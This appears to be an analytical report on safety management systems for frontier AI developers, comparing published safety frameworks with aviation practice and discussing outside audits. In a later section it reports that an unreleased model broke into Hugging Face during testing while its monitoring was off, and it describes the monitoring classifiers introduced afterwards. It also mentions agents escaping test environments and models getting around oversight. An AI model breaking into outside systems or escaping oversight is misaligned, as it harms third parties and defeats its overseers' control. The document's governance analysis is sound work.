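# Safety management systems for frontier AI developers and the role of outside auditors

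## What a safety management system is and what assurance means

A safety management system (SMS) is the organised way a company with dangerous operations sets safety policy, finds and controls hazards, checks that the controls work, and trains and informs staff. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, railways and chemical plants run such systems, often because the law requires it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, defines an SMS in *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation* as a formal, top-down approach to managing safety risk across the whole organisation.

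Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly published safety frameworks, which are narrower than safety management systems. A safety framework describes how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most of the public argument about AI safety is also about the models, but the company matters too because accidents tend to have organisational causes. Rosenkrans (2016), in *Cutting Edge SMS*, reports the view of Kathy Fox, then chair of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, that many and perhaps most accidents result from a breakdown in how an organisation found its hazards and managed its risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI and adds that safety audits of organisations are uncommon in the field.

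### From following rules to managing risk

For most of aviation's history, safety work started after a crash. Investigators found the cause, the authorities wrote a rule against it, and inspectors checked that airlines obeyed. According to GE Aerospace's *Safety Management System* (2025), an engine maker's account of its own system, safety management systems (SMSs) emerged in the late twentieth century and became widespread in the early twenty-first, once the industry had seen that it could prevent many incidents by looking for hazards beforehand.

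A rule covers only the danger its author had in mind, and strict enforcement can itself harm safety. John Allen directed flight standards at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before becoming JetBlue's head of safety. He told the meeting Rosenkrans covered that FAA inspectors had felt bound to use enforcement as their first response, and that this "really hurts safety". There were too few inspectors to work through violations and also address the highest risks. An airline that expects a penalty also has little reason to share its data. The FAA later gave its inspectors other ways to respond to unintentional deviations.

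*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as one from rule-based to goal-based regulation, in which the authority sets the result and the company has to work out and show how it will get there. The paper gives 2006 as the date of the first safety management manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards. ICAO then gathered the safety management provisions scattered over six annexes to its founding convention into a new one, *Annex 19*. According to that annex, ICAO's Council adopted the text on 25 February 2013 and made it applicable from 14 November that year.

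In August 2010, the US Congress passed an Act requiring the FAA to mandate an SMS at every "part 121" air carrier, a category that includes the large passenger airlines. The deadline was 30 July 2012, according to the FAA's final rule, but the FAA did not issue the rule until January 2015. It is now Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5). In April 2024, the FAA extended it to more companies, including those that hold both the design certificate and the production certificate for the same aircraft (Eick 2024, *Safety Management Systems 14 CFR Part 5 Overview*).

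That extension to manufacturers matters for AI because a frontier developer is more like an aircraft or engine manufacturer than an airline. The developer makes the system whose behaviour is in question, whereas an airline buys aircraft that a regulator has already certified.

Aviation's existing rules still apply under an SMS. The 2021 text of Part 5 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the SMS itself to ensure compliance with the other aviation standards. Allen described compliance as a given and the SMS as a way to go beyond it. AI developers have far fewer detailed technical rules to follow, so they would have to rely more on their SMS for safety.

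### The four components and twelve elements

ICAO's SMS framework has four components and twelve elements. It appears in an appendix to Annex 19 and, according to the outline of ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), will remain there when the amendment becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. The examples in the two right-hand columns below are illustrations, and the last column does not describe any particular developer's practice.

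| Component | ICAO's elements | At an airline | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | 1.1 Management commitment; 1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities; 1.3 Appointment of key safety personnel; 1.4 Coordination of emergency response planning; 1.5 SMS documentation | One accountable executive answers for the SMS and controls the money and staff it needs | One named executive answers for safety during training as well as at release, and can hire more people to monitor the models |
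| Safety risk management | 2.1 Hazard identification; 2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation | A manufacturer warns of false airspeed readings; the airline assesses the hazard and briefs its crews | Before an AI agent gets internet access, a team lists the ways in which it could do harm and sets limits on it |
| Safety assurance | 3.1 Safety performance monitoring and measurement; 3.2 The management of change; 3.3 Continuous improvement of the SMS | Analysts search flight data for approaches flown too fast, and deal with the cause | Staff track how many alerts from the monitoring software a person reviewed in time, and deal with the cause when the share falls |
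| Safety promotion | 4.1 Training and education; 4.2 Safety communication | Pilots and mechanics learn how to report a concern and hear what came of earlier reports | Researchers learn when to stop a training run and read accounts of earlier near misses |

Part 5 follows the same order, with one subpart for each component and a further one for documents and records.

The components form a loop because assurance findings feed back into risk management. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 5.51* requires a company to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operational procedure, and when its own assurance work finds a hazard or an ineffective risk control. Suppose an AI developer lets a coding agent fetch web pages. This revises an existing system, so a team lists the hazards and chooses a control, such as a short list of permitted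 sites. Assurance staff then monitor the traffic. If they find the agent reaching other sites through a permitted one, the control is ineffective and the matter goes back to risk management.

The airline JetBlue, for example, found that its departments described the causes of events in different terms, so nobody could see a trend across them. It built a common vocabulary, which let analysts compare a pilot who types the wrong figures into the flight computer with a ramp worker who loads cargo wrongly, and look for a condition that contributed to both errors. A risk that shows a trend then moves up through the company until it reaches someone with authority to accept it or pay for a fix.

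The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) calls assurance the most active component of an airline's SMS, because policy and promotion set up structures that then need less daily attention, and the airline's risk management largely extends the hazard analysis from certification. A frontier developer could not rely on certification for that analysis, so its risk management would have to include the original work, repeated for each new model.

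Having an SMS is also a matter of degree. The journal article *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* sets out maturity levels from A to E for individual elements of an SMS. For documentation, an organisation at level A has no safety management procedures in its operations manuals, while one at level B has begun to write these procedures.

A company can also have a documented SMS that it does not follow. On 13 March 2011 a Boeing 737 of the Canadian airline Sunwing took off from Toronto with erroneous air data on its instruments. Nobody was hurt. Boeing had already told operators that such events were happening more often than predicted, but Sunwing had not analysed the notice as a hazard or circulated it widely to its pilots. After the flight, the airline judged the event too minor to report or to investigate fully. The Transportation Safety Board heard of it only because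 the crew had reported an overweight landing, as the rules required. Sunwing's SMS manual contained a procedure for hazard analysis, but the company did not practise it. Fox commented in Rosenkrans's article that an SMS adopted grudgingly "may exist on paper but not at all in day-to-day operations".

Smaller operators have put the complaint differently. Aviation Week's *Just Forget Safety Management System* cites comments on a proposed FAA rule that called an SMS an onerous administrative task and a burden that smothers small companies. The columnist replies that a professionally run operator should be doing what an SMS requires anyway. That seems right about the content of an SMS, but a legal duty to have one can produce the paperwork without the practice, as it did at Sunwing.

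### System, framework and safety case

Safety management systems, safety frameworks and safety cases are often confused in writing on AI safety. A safety management system (SMS) is how an organisation manages safety. A safety framework is a document the organisation publishes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use.

For example, a developer about to release a model with strong hacking skills might have a safety framework that promises not to release models above a certain skill level without certain safeguards. The safety case would cite test results to argue that this model is safe enough with these safeguards and these users. The SMS would determine who had the authority to delay the release, whether anyone checked that the safeguards were switched on, and what happened when an engineer reported that they were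 not. A company can publish a careful framework and fail to follow it, or write a sound safety case and change the model a month later, when the case may no longer hold.

Frameworks are the newest of the three. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy began as a pilot that September. This was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, many developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of their own. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies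 with a published framework and notes that new legislation increasingly includes these documents in reporting requirements. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to what began as a voluntary statement.

Frameworks are deliberately narrow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, they typically cover a small set of severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards. The Forum adds that many developers also have broader risk management policies. Something missing from a framework may therefore be covered by the company's other policies, but an outsider who has only the framework cannot tell whether it is.

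Safety cases came to AI from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start sketching a safety case when they plan a training run, hold back deployment until the case has passed an internal review, and keep it up to date afterwards. To follow that advice, a developer needs people to write the case, people to review it and a rule that makes the review binding, which together form a good part of an SMS. The method is still young in practice, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration. Touzet and colleagues caution that a safety case is an argument for a conclusion, and that its writers do not set out to map every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is.

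### Proposals to bring the SMS to AI developers

No published proposal seems to apply all of ICAO's four components and twelve elements to a frontier AI developer. Several come close, but each uses only part of the framework.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, may be the closest to an SMS. It draws on aviation and nuclear power and recommends that developers do as much of the risk management work as possible before the final training run, when it burdens them least. Both the framework and an SMS have four parts, so they are easy to confuse, but they divide the work differently. The framework's risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment would all fall within ICAO's safety risk management. Its fourth part, risk governance, covers organisational structure and accountability and overlaps with safety policy, while no part is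 devoted to assurance or promotion.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) looks at what companies can do together, rather than how a single developer should run itself. It draws four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power, and turns them into five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ.

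In September 2026, public figures also took up parts of the aviation comparison. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called some accidents unavoidable and wanted AI companies to report and investigate them on the model of the FAA and the NTSB. Reporting and investigation are only one input to an SMS. Two days later Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* presents her remark alongside industry views that such a regime would involve an international body, national regulators and agreed rules, all of which would be outside the company.

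Other fields have adopted the whole structure more readily. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, describes the same four areas for health care but warns that no one SMS fits every organisation.

The main doubt about transferring these systems to AI is technical. Airline analysts can set upper and lower bounds for approach speed and flag every flight outside them because they know what a stable approach looks like. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable blueprint of their models, which come out of an optimisation process that nobody can fully interpret. The National Academies warn that even in aviation, monitoring built on traditional data and criteria may miss critical problems when the technology changes radically. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate frontier models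 and suit narrower systems, while developers' emerging practices often fit badly with established risk management. The doubt applies most to the numbers that an AI developer's SMS would track, and much less to naming an accountable executive or protecting people who report problems, since neither depends on understanding how a model works.

### Two meanings of assurance

In an SMS, the company does assurance for itself. Part 5, as the National Academies describe it, requires an airline to monitor its safety performance and run a confidential reporting system that employees can use without being punished. The airline must also assess whether it complies with its own risk controls, whether new hazards have appeared and whether the SMS performs as it should, and then correct any deficiencies it finds. This internal assurance primarily serves the airline's own managers.

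Accountants, insurers and regulators, however, usually use "assurance" to mean a conclusion that others can rely on, reached by a party outside the company on evidence and against stated criteria. This is independent assurance. A company's monthly checks of its own accounts are internal assurance, and they do not replace the independent auditor's opinion that its shareholders read.

The word "audit" can refer to a company's own assurance as well as to an outside check. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, for example, observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and note what goes wrong and what helps things go right. The airline then uses the results in its own safety assurance. An internal audit unit is also part of the company, even though it reports to the board and is independent of the teams it examines.

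The roles of outside evaluators and auditors are also blurred. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a document that executives of six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and may never look at the company. An external auditor checks the company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A developer could honour the pledge by working with either, but the public would learn different things depending on which it chose.

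*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most detailed proposal so far for the auditor's job. More than 30 researchers and governance experts wrote it with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who launched an institute called AVERI to promote such audits. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit supports. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AAL-1 roughly matches present practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while AAL-4 would be strong enough to support treaties between states.

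Internal and independent assurance depend on each other more than their definitions suggest. A developer's own staff can watch every training run and act the same day, but they work for the people whose decisions they check. External auditors are more independent but see far less. If the developer keeps good records of its internal checks, an external auditor can sample the records, repeat some of the checks and judge whether the checking works. Without those records, the auditor has to test the controls directly during the engagement and can conclude very little about the months before it began.

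## What published safety frameworks contain and lack

An organisation that adopts an SMS usually starts with a gap analysis, which compares what it already does with what an SMS requires. For each required element, a team looks for an existing arrangement that meets it, such as a named person, a written procedure or a set of records. The team marks the element present, partial or absent and notes the evidence. An implementation plan then gives each gap an owner and a date.

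Element 1.4 in ICAO's list, for example, is emergency response planning. An AI developer might have a security team on call and a procedure for leaked customer data, but no procedure for an agent that has escaped its test environment. The assessment team would mark the element as partial, and the plan would name someone responsible for writing and rehearsing the missing procedure.

A team inside the company can also ask staff whether they follow the procedures. An outsider sees only what the company publishes, so an outside gap analysis can find gaps only in the company's stated commitments. Sunwing would have passed such an analysis for hazard analysis because its manual included the procedure.

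### The frameworks now in force

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. All five published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Its first part names capabilities that call for stronger protection:

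- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- replacing the scarce experts that a team would need to develop new ones
- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets
- automating the work of top research teams

For each capability, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. The policy also commits the company to a public roadmap of safety goals, a Risk Report every three to six months and governance measures.

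OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, deals with new capabilities that could cause severe harm and sorts them into three "Tracked Categories", one of which is biological and chemical capabilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers released models, but it covers internally used models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. When announcing this framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

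OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The company said on 18 August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks and models threats. The institute lists no progress for xAI.

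### Anthropic's policy against the twelve elements

Anthropic's framework is a useful first case because it received the highest marks in both scored assessments discussed below. Any element it lacks is fairly likely, though not certain, to be missing from other developers' frameworks too.

Nobody seems to have published a mapping of a developer's framework onto ICAO's twelve elements, so the marks in this table are the author's own. "Present" means the policy commits Anthropic to the substance of the element for catastrophic risks, the only risks it covers. "Partial" means it commits the company to some of that substance, and "absent" means none of the policy's four numbered sections contains such a commitment.

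| SMS element | Mark | Supporting clause in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Management commitment | Present | 4(8): the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the Board approves them. Section 2: the company sets public safety goals and reports on them |
| 1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities | Partial | 3.4(3): the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. No single person answers for the whole |
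| 1.3 Appointment of key safety personnel | Present | 4(1): a designated Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy and oversees the resources for it |
| 1.4 Coordination of emergency response planning | Absent | No clause sets out a plan for an emergency at the company |
| 1.5 SMS documentation | Partial | 4(8): the company publishes the current policy and a log of changes. No clause calls for a manual of the procedures beneath it |
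| 2.1 Hazard identification | Partial | 3.3: each Risk Report gives the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. No clause requires an open-ended search for new ones |
| 2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation | Present | 3.3: for each threat, the company analyses the risk that remains after its mitigations |
| 3.1 Safety performance monitoring and measurement | Partial | 3.3: Risk Reports discuss how effective the mitigations are. No clause requires safety performance indicators with target values |
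| 3.2 The management of change | Partial | 3.1: a significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one, triggers a new published analysis. For the internal model it may come up to 30 days after the company has recognised the risk |
| 3.3 Continuous improvement of the SMS | Partial | 4(6) and 4(7): the company regularly reviews its implementation of the policy, and about once a year commissions an outside review of whether it kept to the main procedures |
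| 4.1 Training and education | Absent | No clause requires safety training for staff |
| 4.2 Safety communication | Present | 4(3): all staff with regular clearance receive Risk Reports with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees receive them in full |

In total, four elements are present, six are partial and two are absent. All three assurance elements are partial, which fits a general pattern in safety frameworks. They cover how to judge a model in much more detail than how to keep checking that the company's controls still work.

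The most serious of these gaps is probably in the management of change. In an SMS, the risk review comes before the change takes effect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which is a form of prior review. But the policy lets the company change a safeguard described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic adds only that it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

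Some of the marks are debatable. Continuous improvement is marked partial because the annual outside review will, in Anthropic's words, "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review by following every procedure, even if the procedures failed to reduce risk. But continuous improvement could also count as present, because the roadmap sets goals for better mitigations and Anthropic replaces those goals as it meets them.

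The two absences are the weakest evidence about the company itself. Anthropic very probably trains its staff and has some plan for a security emergency, but it has not committed to either in this policy.

### The other four developers

For the other companies, the best recent evidence on the frameworks as a group is the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey that five companies answered, including all the developers discussed here except xAI. Seven experts graded the domains from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework and a B for governance and accountability.

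The table gives the grades of the other four, with one criticism or piece of advice from the panel for each. The author again made the match to SMS elements.

| Developer | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | A gap the panel identified | SMS element concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C | The company should assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, rather than after | 3.2 The management of change |
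| Google DeepMind | C | C- | It is unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the executives | 1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities |
| Meta | C- | D+ | The framework needs auditing mechanisms | 3.3 Continuous improvement of the SMS |
| xAI | D | F | No procedure connects the breach of a threshold to a deployment decision | 2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation |

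The panel gave the advice it thought most important, so its findings do not rate the frameworks on each of the twelve elements. For example, the panel did not mention staff training at Meta, but this does not show whether Meta's framework covers it.

Ziosi and colleagues, in their Oxford comparison of frameworks with international standards, found that OpenAI gave responsibility for managing risk to a Safety Advisory Group and Google gave it to an AGI Safety Council. An SMS needs one accountable executive instead of a group. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leadership can override the advisory group. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with an oversight role, but that does not replace an executive who answers for the result. Element 1.2, on accountability, therefore looks partial at best in both companies.

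xAI's low grades need some caution. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but a company that does not answer a survey also gives its reviewers less evidence to find. The missing link between thresholds and decisions is harder to excuse, since connecting them is the main purpose of a safety framework.

The panel asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable. In Anthropic's current policy, some thresholds are more measurable than others. The threshold for automated AI research is numerical. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with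 basic technical backgrounds. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed that threshold.

### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed scoring of frameworks comes from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve companies that had published a framework against 65 weighted criteria. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 resulting scores, so a company that disputes its score can see exactly where it lost points.

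Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. According to the study, a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, which do not match the four components of an SMS. The last column of this table shows roughly where each dimension's content would go in an SMS.

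| SaferAI dimension | Median score | Best practices combined | Place in an SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | Safety risk management |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | Safety risk management |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | Mostly safety risk management; the monitoring of controls belongs to safety assurance |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | Mostly safety policy; audit belongs to safety assurance and risk culture to safety promotion |

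The mismatch arises because the study took its criteria from SaferAI's own risk management framework, which has no separate part for assurance or promotion. The scores spread those subjects over two dimensions, so they don't directly show a company's performance on assurance or promotion. The study also uses "assurance processes" to mean ways of producing positive evidence that a model is safe when security and usage safeguards are insufficient. This is closer to a safety case than to internal assurance.

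Some of the criteria bear directly on an SMS. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is part of hazard identification. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

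Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualified their commitments to important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The companies tended to promise to develop mitigations rather than specify them in advance. Such commitments are nearly impossible to break, so they barely help an outsider predict what a company will do.

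The study acknowledges that its scores involve subjective judgment and measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. SaferAI also scored companies against a framework developed by its own staff, so a company that managed risk well by a different design could lose points for the difference. The Future of Life Institute's index partly shares this problem, because the four indicators in its safety framework domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. Both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

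Later revisions have made part of the study out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 or an earlier version of its policy, since the next one came out in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company has since dropped its pledge to pause and added the roadmap and the regular Risk Reports. A new scoring would probably raise its marks for transparency and lower those for firm commitments, and it is hard to guess whether the total would rise or fall.

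OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not changed since the study, but scoring the company today would also require including the Frontier Governance Framework. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the revisions that the Future of Life Institute praises mostly concern risk identification, though some may predate SaferAI's scoring. The findings on governance are less outdated, since in July 2026 the institute was still advising Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit.

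### Comparison with international standards

A company could also compare its framework with the standards that other industries use. Ziosi and colleagues did this for the 2025 versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They mainly used ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They looked for lessons from the standards that could improve the frameworks, and vice versa, but gave no scores.

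The frameworks left out some basic steps. Under a risk standard, an organisation should define risk, usually by the severity and likelihood of harm, and then explain why it chose its risk threshold. Frameworks often went straight from a test result to a required safeguard. For example, a framework might require stricter security if a model passes a test of hacking skill. The reader still does not know how likely an attack has become, how much damage it would do or why this test score was the right trigger.

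The comparison also found that most frameworks were vague about resources or did not mention them, although risk standards emphasize that the people responsible need enough staff and money to do the work. Anthropic's current policy does require its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but this gives the officer less power than control of the budget would.

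The standards rarely mention stress-testing by third parties, which several developers promise, and the general ones do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone.

Ziosi and colleagues set aside standards for management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, which govern how an organisation runs its processes as a whole. These standards most closely resemble an SMS. OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. Being informed by a standard is much less than conforming to it, which an external auditor could check.

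### Whether the gaps are real

A developer could fairly reply that it may follow safety practices that its framework omits. Anthropic writes that its policy is only one part of its approach to safety and "is not designed to be comprehensive". OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Publication can also lag behind practice. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting noncompliance, with more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. It published the policy on 24 March, and until then an outsider would have judged the company on the old version.

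A developer's practice can also be worse than a reader of its framework would assume. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. This adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI applied the monitoring to all use of Astra, then its upcoming model, with tools from 7 August, eleven days before it announced the rewrite of its framework.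 Someone reading the April 2025 framework could not have learned that the earlier monitoring was off or that the new monitoring was on.

So a practice's absence from a framework does not prove that the company lacks it, but the omission can still do harm. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a practice they do not know about, and the company can drop it without telling them. The published text is also starting to have legal consequences. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to publish less, or to publish vaguely, which makes information from inside the companies more important. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some of that information, but the answers are self-reported.

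### Whether early, rough frameworks are enough

One can also accept the gaps and deny that they are a failure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in December 2024 that it is better to adopt imperfect frameworks early and improve them by iteration than to wait for rigour. On this view, a median score of 18% is roughly what one should expect from a practice that was about two years old. Stelling and colleagues themselves say that the low scores may be natural in such a young field.

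Events since then give Karnofsky some support. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the companies had waited for a rigorous method, legislators would have had much less to build on. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and some of the additions, such as the regular Risk Reports, fill real gaps.

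SaferAI's study found that revisions had made some commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has sensibly adapted a commitment or backed away from it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines.

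The timing of revisions also matters. OpenAI announced its rewrite after the Hugging Face breach and after finding that Astra might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. Learning from accidents is better than not learning, but aviation worked that way before it adopted safety management systems. Karnofsky's argument depends on companies having an internal process that finds weaknesses early and turns them into revisions. This is the role of safety assurance, and Anthropic's policy only partially meets every element of it.

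His argument is also much stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best practices of all twelve companies combined earned only 28% of the points. The science is immature and nobody has a good method to copy yet, so it makes sense to start with rough risk estimates. In governance, the combined best practices earned 75% and the median company 20%, so most of what the median company lacked was already in competitors' published frameworks. Immature science cannot explain why seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

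## Setting the safety policy and who answers for it

The rest of an SMS depends on the safety policy, which a senior executive signs. It sets out the company's safety goals, who is responsible for safety and what happens in an emergency. Unlike a safety framework, which deals mainly with models and thresholds, the policy deals mainly with the people who make decisions about them.

US aviation law offers a short template. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the text of Part 5 as of August 2025, requires seven things in a safety policy. The right-hand column below gives an example clause for each and does not describe any company's practice.

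| Required content | A clause an AI developer could write |
|---|---|
| Safety objectives | A stop order ends any training run within five minutes |
| A commitment to fulfil them | The chief executive reports the results to the board every quarter |
| A statement on resources | The safety head has a fixed budget for staff and computing |
| A safety reporting policy | Staff report every run in which monitoring was off |
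| Unacceptable behaviour and grounds for discipline | Knowingly disabling a monitor can lead to dismissal |
| An emergency response plan | The engineer on duty can disconnect a cluster without asking anyone |
| A code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority | No release date justifies skipping a required test |

The accountable executive has to sign the policy, communicate it throughout the company and review it regularly.

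AI developers may find the code of ethics, which makes safety the priority, the hardest part to accept. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views and not the company's, he says the aim should be the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Airlines with codes of ethics weigh costs too, but a stated priority still helps when people disagree, because anyone who wants to override a safety objection has to justify doing so.

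### Objectives that someone can check

Part 5 defines a safety objective as "a measurable goal or desirable outcome", so an objective does not have to be measurable. An AI developer should probably require all of its safety objectives to be measurable.

Anthropic's security standard for ASL-3, one of the company's graded sets of safeguards, shows why. According to Karnofsky, some people thought the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders. He considers the wider goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks the company would probably meet the narrower one even without some of the controls it built for the standard. So two teams could have worked towards the same objective and disagreed about whether they had reached it.

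He reports more favorably on the objective of resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in requests about chemical and biological weapons. The goal was ambitious but achievable. It took work from many departments, which the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated through regular meetings with their staff.

Anthropic's safety roadmap now contains goals of this kind. One is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. An outsider with both sets of results could check whether Anthropic had met this goal. Another goal was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported achieving it on 2 April 2026, about five weeks after the new policy took effect. A launch is easy to verify but does not show that risk has fallen, so the company was right to replace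 this goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

### The accountable executive and the safety head

Under Part 5, the accountable executive must have final authority over operations, control the money, control the staff and keep ultimate responsibility for safety performance. At most AI developers, probably only the chief executive meets all four conditions.

The chief executive also answers for revenue, which Part 5 allows because the conditions apply "irrespective of other functions". The advantage is that an executive who controls the budget cannot blame someone else for refusing to pay for a fix. A safety chief without a budget can identify a hazard correctly but lack the money to address it.

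The disadvantage is that the same person gains from a release and judges whether it is safe. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

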